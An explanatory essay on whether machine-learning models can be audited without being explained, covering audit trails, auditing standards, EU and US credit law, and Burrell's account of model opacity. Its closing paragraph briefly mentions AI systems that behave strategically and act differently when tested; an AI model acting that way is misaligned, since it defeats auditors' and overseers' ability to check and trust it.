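# Explainability and the auditing of machine-learning models: can advanced models leave an audit trail that people can follow?

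## What is being audited, and what an audit trail is

Explainability is the extent to which people can find out why a model produced a particular output. An auditor examines a system against stated criteria and is free to report that the system fails them. Banks, hospitals and employers now let models influence decisions about people, and compliance lawyers, software vendors and researchers commonly claim that nobody can audit a model that nobody can explain. Judging that claim requires some idea of what a model is and what auditors do with one.

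### Models, weights and runs

An ordinary program follows rules that a person wrote. A machine-learning model is a program too, but a set of numbers, its weights, fixes its behaviour, and a training procedure sets those numbers automatically from data. A lender's scoring model can be as small as one line. With invented numbers, it might read:

score = 300 + 2 × income in thousands − 60 × missed payments + 5 × years in current job

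The lender grants a loan at 400 points or more. The weights are 300, 2, −60 and 5, and they were set by a training program rather than by anyone at the lender. The program worked through old loans, some of which had been repaid, and adjusted the four numbers until the scores separated good loans from bad ones about as well as a formula of this shape can. A run is one use of the finished formula. An applicant with an income of 45,000, one missed payment and three years in the job gets 300 + 90 − 60 + 15 = 345 points and is refused. A run doesn't change the weights. They stay the same until somebody trains the model again, which produces a new version.

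A large language model takes in text and returns text. *Auditing large language models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) describes the model's core training task as producing the most likely continuation of a passage. Developers first train the model on a very large body of text from the internet, then adapt it with a far smaller set of examples of the task they want. The model still computes its output by arithmetic with fixed weights, but it has billions of them, and no single weight stands for a recognisable factor such as a missed payment. Operators can also set how much the wording varies, so the same version may give two different answers to the same question.

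Some language models now work as agents. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an AI agent as a system that makes plans, carries out tasks of several steps and acts on its surroundings, for example by creating files or handing work to other agents, with little or no human oversight. Ordinary software runs the language model, performs whatever action the output specifies, adds the result to the text and runs the model again, perhaps hundreds of times for one task. Developers have made substantial progress on agents that complete longer tasks with less supervision, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). In a loan department, a scoring model only returns a number, while an agent could fetch the payslips, look up the credit file, write to the applicant about a missing page and draft the refusal letter. An auditor would then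 have to examine the whole sequence of calculations and actions.

US bank regulators treat these two kinds of model differently. The *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly by the Federal Reserve and two other agencies, replaces guidance from 2011 and covers statistical and quantitative models such as credit scores. It excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving", so a bank has to use its own risk practices to decide which controls suit those systems.

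### Who audits, and what they examine

Mökander and colleagues define auditing as a systematic and independent process of gathering and evaluating evidence about an entity's actions or properties, and reporting the result to the people concerned. The entity may be a model, an organisation or a process. *Auditing AI*, by Cen, Fabrizio and colleagues, defines auditing more simply as checking whether a system satisfies criteria set beforehand. For a loan model, such criteria come from law and bank policy. For language models, Mökander and colleagues thought in 2023 that checking compliance would not be enough, because standards had yet to emerge and one model serves many purposes. They wanted auditors to ask open-ended questions about risk as well.

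*Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), from the international standards body ISO, classifies audits by who performs them. An organisation may audit itself or a supplier, or an outside body may audit the organisation, either to certify it or because a statute requires the audit. In practice, a bank's auditors are its own internal audit department, an outside firm it hires, or a regulator.

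Internal auditors have access to files and staff, but Mökander and colleagues warn that they may collude with the coworkers whose work they examine, and that managers may ignore findings that threaten the business. External auditors are more credible but usually see less. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want independent auditors to have deep, secure access to unpublished company information, at least at the companies that build the most capable systems. They rank audits by four levels of assurance. At the highest level, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company, but they concede that the top two levels are not yet feasible.

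Auditing a model also differs from auditing the process that produced it. A model audit tests the model, for example by comparing last year's scores with this year's defaults or by feeding it applications that differ in one respect. A process audit checks whether the bank ran such tests, who signed off on the results and what happened to any objections. The US guidance, which does not set enforceable standards, separates these jobs. Validation staff judge whether a model performs as expected. Internal audit generally would not repeat their work, but would evaluate whether the bank's practices for managing model risk are rigorous and effective. An internal auditor can therefore finish an audit without examining the model itself, though someone at the bank still has to validate it. Even for validators, the guidance mentions comparison with other models as a possible alternative to measures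 of interpretability.

Brundage and colleagues also argue for the wider view. They say risk arises from the interaction of software, hardware and governance, so a careful test of one component can mislead an auditor about the whole system.

### The trail from ledger to voucher

Auditors took the phrase "audit trail" from bookkeeping. An accounting textbook on O'Reilly's site describes the manual version. A manager in the sales department prepares a journal voucher, a slip listing the amounts, and the approved voucher goes to the department that keeps the general ledger, the firm's central set of accounts. Accounting software keeps a similar trail. When a user posts a voucher in the product that Microsoft's *Audit trail (form)* documents, the program creates an entry with its own number, the transaction's origin, the user's identity, and the date and time.

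An auditor can follow this chain from an invoice forward to the financial statements, or from a line in the statements back to the invoice, according to AccountingTools' *Audit trail definition*. The external auditors of one large university rely heavily on document numbers and user IDs to find the source documents behind the figures, according to the University of Toronto's *Source Documents and the Audit Trail*.

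Bookkeepers only copy and add figures between the voucher and the ledger, so the record of events also fully explains each figure. If the accounts show sales of 1,240, the trail leads to three invoices for 500, 400 and 340, which anyone can add up. An auditor may still doubt that an invoice is genuine, or that the manager should have approved it, but doesn't have to interpret the sum.

Computer security adopted the chronological record. The *audit trail* glossary entry from NIST, the US standards institute, describes a record of system activities that is sufficient to reconstruct the sequence of events around an operation from its beginning to its result. For language models, *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes a ledger that would reveal later tampering and that links technical facts (data, training runs, deployments)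 to approvals, waivers and the reasons people gave for them. An organisation could then reconstruct what changed, when, and who authorised it. In general, an audit trail is a time-ordered record from which an outsider can reconstruct what happened and who authorised it. Some people also expect it to show why something happened, which is difficult with models.

### A refused loan

Suppose a bank's model refuses a loan application. Eight months later an auditor picks the refusal out of the files and asks:

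- Which version of the model ran?
- On what inputs did it run?
- Who approved that version for use?
- Why did the model refuse?
- Did the bank treat similar applicants alike?

After eight months, the bank may have retrained the model, and the people who approved it may have moved on. Ojewale and colleagues describe a similar hypothetical case, in which a bank's chatbot recommends a mortgage to a customer and underwriters find the product unsuitable months later. To investigate, the bank needs to know which version was serving customers at the time, which instructions and settings were active, and who had authorised the release and any emergency fixes. They write that in many current deployments this information is scattered across configuration files, engineering logs and email threads. Their list of what investigators need does not include an explanation of why the model recommended that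 mortgage.

### The claim in its strong and weak forms

Thomas Fox, a lawyer who writes on corporate compliance, argues in Compliance Week that there can be no audit without an explanation. A compliance programme depends on documentation, he reasons, and "you can only document what you can explain". A firm whose model returns only "approved" or "flagged" therefore has nothing to show a regulator who asks for the reasons for a decision. He concludes that a system which cannot explain itself should not make regulatory decisions.

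The weak form of the claim is only that explanations make audits better. *The Big Idea* (Salierno, 2023), an article for internal auditors, attributes this view to Alan Cross, then chief commercial officer of the AI firm Diveplane. Cross argues that explainable AI makes processes "more auditable" because auditors working with a data scientist could see which features of the data drive a decision. Cross had a commercial interest in saying so, but the claim is modest enough to be credible anyway. The article adds that some AI, such as a phone's navigation app, doesn't need a detailed explanation.

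Writers switch between the strong and weak forms without much notice. *A Framework for Responsible AI Systems* (2025) uses both, calling explanations "vital to ensure" auditability in one place and saying they "contribute" to it in another. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) falls somewhere between, describing a lack of explainability as a source of "significant barriers" to auditing. If the strong form is right, a bank with an unexplainable model cannot pass an audit, whereas on the weak form the auditor's job is harder and the report may be less complete.

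### Why "why" is a different kind of question

Questions about which version of a model ran, on what inputs, and who approved it concern events, such as an engineer releasing a version or a committee approving it. People or software can record these events as they happen, and nothing about the model makes that hard. If nobody does, the facts may be lost for good. Answering these questions requires traceability, the ability to link an outcome back to the versions, data, settings and decisions that produced it, and the remedy for poor traceability is better record-keeping.

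Suppose the bank kept the weights, the applicant's data, the code and the settings, so an engineer can run the model again and get the same refusal. If the model is the one-line formula, the auditor needs nothing more. The applicant scored 345, and the missed payment lowered the score by 60 points. Without it, the score would have been 405 and the bank would have granted the loan. If the model instead has millions of weights, the record is just as complete and the second run gives the same refusal, but the auditor has a very long list of multiplications, which more logging would only lengthen. The auditor still lacks an explanation, in terms a person can follow, of what in that arithmetic decided the outcome. Jenna Burrell argued in 2016 that with some models neither disclosure nor better-trained readers would supply one.

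Ojewale and colleagues want a trail to show why a change happened, by which they mean the reasons a person gave, such as a committee's note that the old version had become inaccurate. A log can record such reasons like any other event, but they do not answer the applicant's question, since the committee approved a model and never considered this applicant.

Fox does not distinguish the two. He lists seeing what data the system used, which thresholds it triggered, and the reasoning behind the outcome among the benefits of explainable AI. An ordinary record can hold the data and the thresholds. If "explanation" includes those, the strong form is close to true by definition, because an audit can hardly be done without records. If the word means only an account of the model's computation, Fox has to show that leaving one question unanswered undermines the answers to the other four, and his article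 does not attempt this.

*Auditable by Construction* (Lunyakin, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, shows that a system can keep a good record and still give poor answers. It argues that a financial answer is usable only if it is traceable, explainable and auditable. Its software retrieves passages from company filings for a language model and records where each passage came from and how the software chose it. In a test on 145 questions, every passage had a complete chain back to its source, but correctness stayed between 10 and 12 percent, about the same as with plain keyword search. The record covers how the software chose the evidence, but not how the language model turned that evidence into an answer.

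To answer the remaining question, whether the bank treated similar applicants alike, the auditor has to compare many applications and their outcomes. This doesn't require a fuller log of this one refusal or an account of the computation behind it. But someone first has to decide which applicants count as similar, and even the one-line formula does not settle that. Under the formula, two people with equal incomes and equal records score 45 points apart if one has been in their job for a year and the other for ten. Whether that is fair depends on the audit's criteria.

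## What an explanation must supply to serve as audit evidence

Suppose an auditor asks why a bank's model refused a loan, and the bank provides a letter citing a missed payment. The letter is an explanation, but the auditor can't rely on it yet, because the bank wrote it about its own conduct, possibly months after the refusal and with a complaint pending. Financial auditors have this problem with almost every document a client gives them, and their professional rules address part of it.

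### The standard for an auditor's own file

ISA 230 is the international standard on the papers an auditor keeps during an audit of financial statements. The Irish edition, IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 230* (2023), requires those papers to enable "an experienced auditor, having no previous connection with the audit" to understand the procedures, the evidence, and the significant judgments behind the conclusions. The UK edition, from the accounting regulator FRC, sets the same requirement. This auditor must have practical audit experience and a reasonable grasp of audit processes, the applicable rules, and the client's business and industry.

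Other paragraphs cover what makes such a file dependable. The auditor must identify the items tested precisely enough that someone could find them again, for instance every 125th shipping report starting with number 12345, and record who did the work and who reviewed it. An auditor who finds information that contradicts the conclusion must document how they dealt with it. Once the file is closed, nobody may delete anything until the retention period ends, and anyone who changes the file must record the reason, their name and the date. IAASA also warns that papers written after the work are likely to be less accurate than those written during it, and that an auditor's oral explanation is not adequate support on its own. However, the auditor does not have to document every matter considered.

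ISA 230 was written for audits of financial statements. It does not bind the bank, but governs the auditor's papers, which under the standard are no substitute for the client's own accounting records. The standard applies to models indirectly, because an auditor who relies on the bank's letter must put it in the file, and a second auditor who has never met the bank's engineers must be able to see why that reliance was justified.

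### Six tests, applied to the refused loan

From the second auditor's position, an explanation used as evidence has to be:

- faithful, meaning that it matches the computation that actually produced the refusal;
- complete enough for the question, so that nothing it leaves out would change the answer;
- reproducible, so that the same method applied to the same stored decision gives the same explanation;
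- checkable by someone other than the audited party, without taking the bank's word for it;
- protected against later alteration, so that nobody can rewrite it unnoticed;
- intelligible to a competent reader, here an experienced auditor with some training in models.

ISA 230 suggests most of these, since it requires enough detail, findable items, a closed file and an informed reader. It covers the first and the fourth less fully, and they matter more here because the bank is explaining itself.

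An explanation can pass several of the tests and still be worthless as audit evidence. Suppose the bank's software puts "insufficient income" in every refusal letter because low income is behind most refusals. The letter is intelligible because the phrase is clear, reproducible because the software always picks it, and protected because the bank seals each letter on the day it goes out. But it isn't faithful, because the missed payment determined the result of the computation for this applicant. The seal protects the letter from later changes whether or not the reason it gives is true.

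The letter that gives the missed payment as the reason for the refusal is accurate for the one-line formula, because the applicant would have passed without the missed payment. But the applicant would also have passed with an income of 72,500 instead of 45,000, or with fourteen years in the job instead of three. The letter fully answers an applicant who wants to know whether a clean record would have secured the loan, but not an auditor who wants to know whether the bank puts young people at a disadvantage for their short careers, because it leaves out years in the job. Whether an explanation is complete therefore depends on the question, so nobody can certify one as complete in general.

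The full list of multiplications from a model with millions of weights has the opposite fault, because people can't follow it. It passes every other test. It is faithful, complete and the same each time, anyone with the weights can check it, and the bank can seal it.

Some widely used methods explain a decision by making small random changes to the inputs and measuring how the output changes, so two runs may rank the factors differently. The bank can prevent this by storing the random numbers used, but a reproducible explanation may still be wrong.

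An auditor needs access to the model to check the letter's explanation. If the auditor can run the stored model with the missed payment removed and the refusal becomes an approval, the auditor has independently confirmed at least that part of the letter. If the bank bought the model from a vendor, even the bank may be unable to check much more than this. According to the Federal Reserve guidance, vendors may withhold the underlying code, data or methodology as proprietary.

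All six tests assess the explanation, not whether the decision was sound. In *Explainable AI for EU AI Act compliance audits*, Damen, Wiersma and colleagues built a small credit model to demonstrate explanation methods to internal auditors. Out of 200 loans, the model classified 59 as bad risks, but 38 of those were good. A bank that followed the model would have been wrong in nearly two thirds of its refusals, and even a perfect explanation of each refusal wouldn't have revealed that. Damen and colleagues therefore want auditors to read explanations alongside figures on the model's performance.

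### What the law asks for

A legal rule may require records of what happened, reasons for a decision, or results showing how a model performs across many cases. People who say that "the law requires explainability" tend not to distinguish between these.

| Rule | Mainly demands | Who receives it | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 12 | Records | The system's operators and the authorities | Due for credit scoring from 2 December 2027 |
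| EU AI Act, Article 13 | Information for interpreting outputs | The organisation using the system | Due for credit scoring from 2 December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Reasons | The person affected | Probably gives way to another EU law for consumer credit |
| EU data protection law, Article 15(1)(h) | Reasons | The person affected | In force; Court of Justice ruling of February 2025 |
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Reasons | The applicant | In force |
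| US bank guidance on model risk | Results, with some records | The bank and its supervisors | Current since April 2026; not enforceable |

The AI Act classes the scoring of people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Article 12 requires developers to make high-risk systems able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 13 requires these systems to be transparent enough for the organisation using them, here the bank, to interpret their output, and to come with instructions that cover their capabilities and limits. Both provisions help the bank and its supervisors but give the applicant nothing directly. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed these duties for systems such as credit scoring to December 2027 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026).

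The Act's "right to explanation" usually refers to Article 86. It covers decisions that are based on the output of certain high-risk systems, have legal or similarly significant effects, and are considered by the affected person to harm their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can ask the organisation for clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. A bank could partly meet this requirement by explaining that a model produced the score, that staff refuse anyone who scores below 400, and which facts about the applicant weighed most. Article 86 doesn't expressly require an account of the model's computation.

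The article may hardly matter for loans, because it applies only where EU law does not already provide the right, and Górski (2026) argues in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* that the Consumer Credit Directive does. Its Article 18(8) entitles consumers to a clear explanation of a creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing, including its logic, risks and effects. Member states are due to apply it from 20 November 2026. Górski finds the content of the right "anything but clear", since "logic" could mean anything from a list of the data used to a full set of formulas.

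Two readings of the AI Act go further than its text. Damen and colleagues infer from the right to an explanation that the Act implicitly calls for explanation methods, which is plausible where a bank uses a model too complex to read. Pavlidis's *Unlocking the Black Box* (2024), written before the final text was published, claims that without clear explanations of how a system reaches its decisions, the authorities have "no way to ensure compliance". This applies the strong form of the claim about auditing to regulators, and the finished Act is evidence against it. An authority doesn't need an explanation of a system's decisions to establish that the system keeps no logs. The Act also lets the national authorities that enforce it see source code in some circumstances.

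### Reasons for the applicant and evidence for the auditor

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) considered what an applicant is owed. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy. The agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and it gave her a score. This explanation was short and readable, but the score showed very good credit standing, which contradicted the refusal.

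The Vienna court that referred the case had appointed an expert to say what she would need. He listed her data, the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. He also wanted a list of the scores the same rule produced in the six months before hers and the six months after. She could have used the formula and her own values to recalculate her score, and the other scores to check whether the company really used that formula. The court worried that, without some means of checking, any company could give false information and the right would be useless.

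The CJEU held that she was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The Vienna court could, however, find it sufficient to tell her how far changes in her personal data would have altered the result. Under the six tests, the judgment requires faithfulness and intelligibility and accepts modest completeness. The CJEU did not adopt the expert's list as the standard for what she must receive.

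Checking the explanation is left largely to supervisory authorities and courts. If a company believes that the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give that material to the authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the customer may see. An authority that holds the material can compare it with what the company told the customer, which the customer alone often could not do. The judgment also rules out an Austrian provision that generally denied access wherever a trade secret was at stake.

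US law shows a similar division. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires a lender that refuses credit to give the applicant specific reasons, or to say that the applicant may ask for them. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, the lender must state the principal reasons, and saying that the applicant missed a qualifying score isn't enough. The official commentary adds that the reasons must accurately describe factors the lender actually considered or scored. The lender doesn't have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of employment" would be enough. This duty is set by statute, and the banking agencies' withdrawal of older guidance in April 2026 didn't change it.

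A refusal letter could satisfy either system of law and still be poor audit evidence. If it tells the applicant that she would have been approved with a clean record, she can dispute the missed payment or apply again later. The auditor needs things that most applicants could not use: the stored inputs, the model version and some way of confirming the letter's claim. The auditor may also ask questions that would not occur to the applicant, such as how often the bank gives the same reason to people it should have accepted.

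Guidance from the OCC (2011), which supervises US national banks, called for documentation detailed enough for people unfamiliar with a model to understand how it operates, its limitations and its key assumptions. This is close to ISA 230's test of what an unconnected auditor could understand, but applied to the bank's own records. The three agencies' 2026 replacement says only that adequate documentation helps, for example with continuity and with tracking recommendations. It keeps "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective experts with enough standing to bring about changes, and still describes comparing a model's outputs with what later happened.

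A bank can now drop the older kind of documentation without going against the text of the guidance. But the Federal Reserve version warns that supervisors may still act on violations of law, or on unsafe practices that stem from poor management of model risk. The guidance leaves out generative and agentic systems, but OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced in April a plan to ask for information on how banks use them.

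### Explaining the model or justifying the decision

Górski argues that lawyers should ask for justifications rather than explanations. On his account, explanation is a technical notion that grew out of developers' need to debug and improve models. Consumers need something they can act on, and a list of weights or factor scores does not give them that. He borrows a distinction from the philosophy of science between the context of discovery, how somebody arrived at a conclusion, and the context of justification, the reasons that support it. A judge is expected to set out the facts, the law and an argument connecting them, not the brain activity that led to her ruling. A Polish court also cannot justify its ruling merely by saying that an expert decided the matter, and Górski wants the same rule to apply to a bank that relies on a credit score.

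Explaining a model doesn't show that a lender was entitled to use it as it did. A one-line scoring formula can explain a refusal completely, down to the 15 points for three years in the job, but whether a lender may count years in the job is a legal question. The Consumer Credit Directive confines assessments to relevant and accurate information on a person's financial and economic circumstances. Somebody has to argue that length of employment qualifies, and more detail about the formula's weights would not supply that argument.

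The comparison with a judge is weaker than it looks, because a judge both makes the decision and writes the reasons, and an appeal court can examine whether the reasons support the decision. In the bank, a model produces the refusal and somebody else writes the reasons. Suppose the applicant did miss a payment, the bank's policy allows refusal on that ground, and an employee explains this clearly. If the refusal actually depended on the applicant's postcode, which may stand in for ethnic origin, everything the employee wrote could be true and still mislead an auditor looking for discrimination. Górski warns that seemingly neutral data can bring race or gender into a score, but his remedy does not detect this, because a justification can be intelligible without reflecting how the model produced its result.

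An auditor could test the justification without inspecting the model by looking for other applicants with one missed payment and similar finances. If the bank lent to many of them, the stated reason doesn't explain this refusal. But banks use models partly because models separate applicants whom a written policy treats alike. A justification drawn from the policy can't explain why one of these applicants got a loan and another didn't, so the bank would have to overrule the model or find out what the model had responded to.

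Górski's paper also contains a milder position that this objection does not defeat. The right proposed in its abstract would cover both technical explanation and legal justification, although the title opposes explainable AI and the conclusion calls justifiability the only path to genuine transparency. The milder position also fits the CJEU ruling better, because a company that must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied cannot meet that duty with reasons composed afterwards, even if they are legally sound.

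## Burrell's argument that trained models are opaque by construction

Burrell's 2016 article *How the Machine 'Thinks'*, published in *Big Data & Society*, is about systems that sort and rank, such as credit scoring, fraud detection and spam filters. She called them opaque because the people who receive a result rarely have any concrete sense of how or why it followed from the inputs. Burrell thought this opacity had three causes, including the secrecy that legal critics tended to blame, and that a remedy for one would do little about the others.

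### Secrecy, lack of skill, and mismatch

A company or a state may deliberately hide how its system works, to keep an advantage over competitors or to stop people from gaming it. The remedy is to disclose how it works or, where publication would do harm, to have an auditor examine the code in confidence, as the legal scholar Frank Pasquale proposed.

Disclosure only helps people who can read code, and most people can't. Burrell's remedy for this problem is to teach more people to program and to reason about computation.

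The last cause is a mismatch between "mathematical optimization in high-dimensionality" and the way people reason. Optimisation is the search for weights that produce the fewest errors on the training data. Each input is one dimension, and the search adjusts the weights on thousands of them at once. People explain decisions with a few factors that mean something to them, such as a missed payment, but the search does not favour weights that fit such an explanation.

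Virginia Tech's *Reading Group Summary*, from a 2019 workshop, lists two of Burrell's suggestions for dealing with this opacity. Developers can simplify a model by working out which features matter most to the result and removing the rest, or someone can test the results for discrimination without asking how or why the model reached them. Neither approach makes the original model readable, because simplifying replaces it with a different model and testing examines only its results.

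A bank that buys its scoring model may face all three causes. The vendor keeps the code secret, the bank's staff couldn't read it anyway, and the model has millions of weights. If the vendor hands everything over and the bank hires specialists, only the mismatch remains.

### The digit network

Burrell's first demonstration is a small neural network that recognises handwritten digits. Each image is 8 pixels by 8, so the network receives 64 brightness values. The network has 25 "hidden" units between the input and the output. Each hidden unit multiplies every pixel value by a separate weight, adds up the results and passes on a single number. The output units combine those 25 numbers in the same way to decide which digit the image shows.

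Someone explaining how they recognise a 7 might mention a horizontal bar with a diagonal line below it. Burrell looked at which pixels each hidden unit responded to and found no such strokes. Training had divided the work among the 25 units, but not into subtasks that a person would name.

She also pointed out that a second training run on the same images would produce different weights, because the starting values are random. *Neural Networks Learning* (2018), a blog post that works through a similar exercise from Andrew Ng's online machine-learning course, explains why they are random. If all the hidden units began with identical weights, they would compute the same number and receive the same correction after every error, and the network would end up with 25 copies of one unit. The exercise therefore draws each starting weight at random between −0.12 and 0.12. Training then improves the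 weights step by step, and different starting weights lead to different final ones. Accuracy on the training images is about 95 percent, plus or minus one point depending on the starting weights.

Some differences between two training runs are trivial, as when unit 4 in one network does the job of unit 19 in the other and only the numbering has changed. But two networks may also divide the work differently and disagree about an untidy digit, even if they are equally accurate overall. Similarly, a bank could retrain its lending model on the same old loans and refuse a borderline applicant whom the previous version would have accepted, with nothing in the data or the bank's policy to explain the change. If the bank stores the starting values and the other settings, an engineer can repeat the training exactly, but the only explanation this gives for the refusal is that training started from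 a different set of random numbers.

However, randomness does not make the finished network harder to read, because its weights are fixed and an auditor examines one particular set of them. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) distinguishes "prediction opacity", which concerns the finished function that turns inputs into outputs, from "learning opacity", which concerns the process that produced that function. Random starting values contribute mainly to learning opacity. Burrell's observation about missing strokes concerns prediction opacity, so it needs separate evidence.

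That evidence is mixed. The blog post plots the weights of its own 25 hidden units and describes them as rough detectors of "strokes and other patterns", although its images are larger, at 20 pixels by 20. The University of Toronto lecture slide *The weights learned by the 100 hidden units* likewise reports that units trained on handwritten 2s learn mostly local features, but that network was trained to reconstruct images, not to tell digits apart. The appearance of the weights also depends on how the network was trained. According to scikit-learn's *Visualization of MLP weights on MNIST*, documentation for a widely used software library, weights that look unstructured may belong to units the network never used, and longer training would have made the weights in its own example look much smoother.

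So Burrell's pictures don't show that digit networks in general lack recognisable parts. The other pictures don't settle the question either, because calling a smudge of weights a stroke detector is a judgment by eye. Even if one hidden unit does respond to horizontal bars, an auditor would still have to find out how the output units combine its signal with those of the other 24.

### The spam filter

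The second, much simpler demonstration is a spam filter that Burrell took from the same online course. The course handout, *Programming Exercise 6*, describes how it works. Software converts each email to lower case, replaces every web address with one standard word and reduces words to their stems, so that "discount" and "discounted" count as the same word. It then checks which of the 1,899 words in a fixed dictionary occur in the message, ignoring repeats and all other words. Training on 4,000 emails gives every dictionary word a weight. The filter adds up the weights of the words present and classifies the email as spam if the total is high. It classifies about 98.5 percent of 1,000 new emails correctly.

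Burrell printed some of the weights. "Our" has 0.500810, "click" 0.464474 and "visit" 0.369730, so all three push a message towards spam. "Nigeria", which many people associate with email fraud, has −0.001861 and so counts very slightly in a message's favour. If a short message contains these four dictionary words and no others, the sum is

0.500810 + 0.464474 + 0.369730 − 0.001861 = 1.333153

Before classifying a message, the filter adds a constant, set during training, to the message's total. Burrell does not print this constant, but suppose it is −1 and that any score above zero means spam. The message then scores about 0.33 and is classified as spam. Without "our" it would score −0.17, without "click" −0.13 and without "visit" −0.04, so deleting any one of the three would have kept it out of the spam folder. Deleting "Nigeria" would have made no difference.

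Burrell also ran the filter on a scam email in which a stranger offers a share of a fortune in return for help moving it. The filter classed the email as spam, but let it through when she removed the terms for money and the word "please". A human reader recognises this kind of fraud from its story. The filter has no weight for the story, and caught the email because of words that also appear in plenty of honest business letters.

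### Short lists of reasons

Organisations often explain an automated decision by listing the few factors that counted most. US lenders, for example, must give refused applicants the "principal reasons" for the decision. Burrell argues that the understanding people gain from such lists is "at best incomplete" and at worst false reassurance.

The course handout illustrates the incompleteness. It lists the 15 words that point most strongly to spam and prints a sample email asking how much it costs to host a website. The email contains 45 words from the dictionary, but only one of them, the standard word for a dollar amount, is among the top 15. A reader who had only the list would know almost nothing about how the filter arrived at its total for that email.

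False reassurance is the more serious risk for an auditor. "Click", "guarantee" and "price" are all in the top 15, and someone who saw only these three might conclude that the filter detects sales talk much as a person would. But the list also includes "nbsp", web-page code for a blank space, which the cleaning step failed to remove. The filter treats this leftover formatting as evidence of spam. An employee tidying the list for customers would probably delete "nbsp" as meaningless. The remaining entries would all be true, but customers would no longer see that the filter uses formatting to identify spam.

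The objection doesn't apply equally to every list. In the four-word message, "our", "click" and "visit" make up almost all of the sum, so a list of those three reasons leaves out very little. The one-line loan formula has only three factors to list. With any model that works by addition, the bank could state how much of the total its listed reasons cover, and an auditor could check that figure. Burrell's warning applies mainly to a list that doesn't show how much it omits.

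### What the demonstrations establish

The spam filter is an odd example for an argument about opacity, because Burrell had every weight and each verdict is a sum that a person could do by hand. For the sample email, this means adding 45 weights and a constant. By the tests that an auditor would apply to the bank's refusal letter, this sum is an excellent explanation, and it is short enough for a person to follow, unlike a list of millions of multiplications.

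People can't take in all 1,899 weights together and say in general what the filter counts as spam. An École Polytechnique course page that uses the same kind of data warns students that deriving very simple rules from a space of 1,899 dimensions "is not easy". The handout says that filters used in practice often have dictionaries of 10,000 to 50,000 words. A larger dictionary makes the filter harder to describe in general but hardly affects the explanation of one decision, because the number of terms in the sum depends on the email.

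The weights are also less informative than they look. The weight for "Nigeria" may be close to zero because the word has little to do with spam, or because most of the fraudulent emails that mention Nigeria also mention money and training put nearly all the weight on the money terms. An auditor can't tell from the weight of −0.001861 whether the filter disadvantages honest businesses in Nigeria, because those businesses may write "please" and "price", which are both in the top 15, more often than other senders do. To find out, she would have to run real emails through the filter and compare the results.

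The spam filter therefore shows that a person can have complete access to a model and the skill to read it, and still not find the kind of reason she hoped for. Sometimes no such reason exists. The true account of the filter's decision is a sum of weights for separate words. That may be unsatisfying, but the weights contain no hidden theory of fraud for a better explanation to reveal.

The digit network is better evidence than the spam filter for a deeper kind of opacity, because its inputs interact. A dark pixel in the middle of the image may count towards an 8 if there are loops around it and towards a 1 if its neighbours on both sides are blank. Nobody can list what each pixel contributes regardless of the others, as one can with words in the filter. Size doesn't explain the difference, since a network of this shape, with ten outputs and the usual constants, has 1,885 weights, about as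 many as the filter. The filter's final weights also don't depend on its starting weights, because training a linear filter of this type has a single best solution, so a second run should end very near the same weights.

Burrell's general argument is that when a computer builds its own way of classifying things, it does so without regard for human comprehension. This is true of the training procedures she describes, which reward only accuracy, so nobody should expect a trained model to be readable, though it can be. The training that produced the one-line loan formula did not reward readability either, but anyone can follow the result because the person who set up the training allowed only three inputs and no interactions, leaving only the weights to be found by the search. Researchers have also found features that people can name inside much larger networks, though nobody designed the training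 to produce them.

Burrell partly anticipates this objection. She accepts that a machine-learning model can be simple enough for people to understand almost all of it, but she thinks such a model is unlikely to be very useful, because models accurate enough to be useful have some unavoidable complexity. Her argument that useful models are opaque "by construction" depends on this claim about accuracy. Neither demonstration tests the claim, because she did not compare the digit network or the spam filter with a simpler model.

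### Auditing the code or auditing what it does

Burrell concludes by recommending a combination of measures, including regulation, open-source alternatives, public education and audits. She wants audits to cover both the code and how the system works, and considers the second more important.

Her own examples suggest why. The spam filter's code only looks up words and adds their weights, and the same few lines would run a filter that penalised every mention of Nigeria. An auditor who read that code would learn only that the filter adds correctly. She would learn more from the weights, but she could misjudge their effect, as the "Nigeria" example shows. Burrell audited how the filter functions when she deleted words from the scam email and ran it again. That test requires no access to the weights, and it revealed behaviour that few people would have guessed from them.

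Burrell is an awkward source to cite for the claim that a model nobody can explain cannot be audited. Pavlidis cites her for the "black box problem", in which people may know a model's inputs and outputs but have difficulty determining how one becomes the other. He then calls explainability a prerequisite for effective regulation and supervision. Burrell describes the same difficulty but concludes that auditors should concentrate on what the system does.

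### Later uses and disputes

Much of the later literature keeps Burrell's three causes of opacity and argues about the mismatch. *Data over dialogue* (2025), a chapter on AI in medicine, calls it "opacity as cognitive mismatch", a label Burrell did not use, and treats it as characteristic of several powerful designs common in medical models. The chapter sets aside secrecy and lack of skill to examine how this one cause affects relations between doctors and patients.

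Other writers have used Burrell's method of matching each cause of opacity to a remedy. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) applies it to AI governance and identifies six forms of opacity. One of the forms it adds arises when the supervised system behaves strategically, and another when a company in effect supervises itself. For each form, the paper considers whether disclosure would be enough. Burrell's spam filter behaves the same whether or not anyone is testing it, so her preference for auditing behaviour does not address a system that might act differently when tested.

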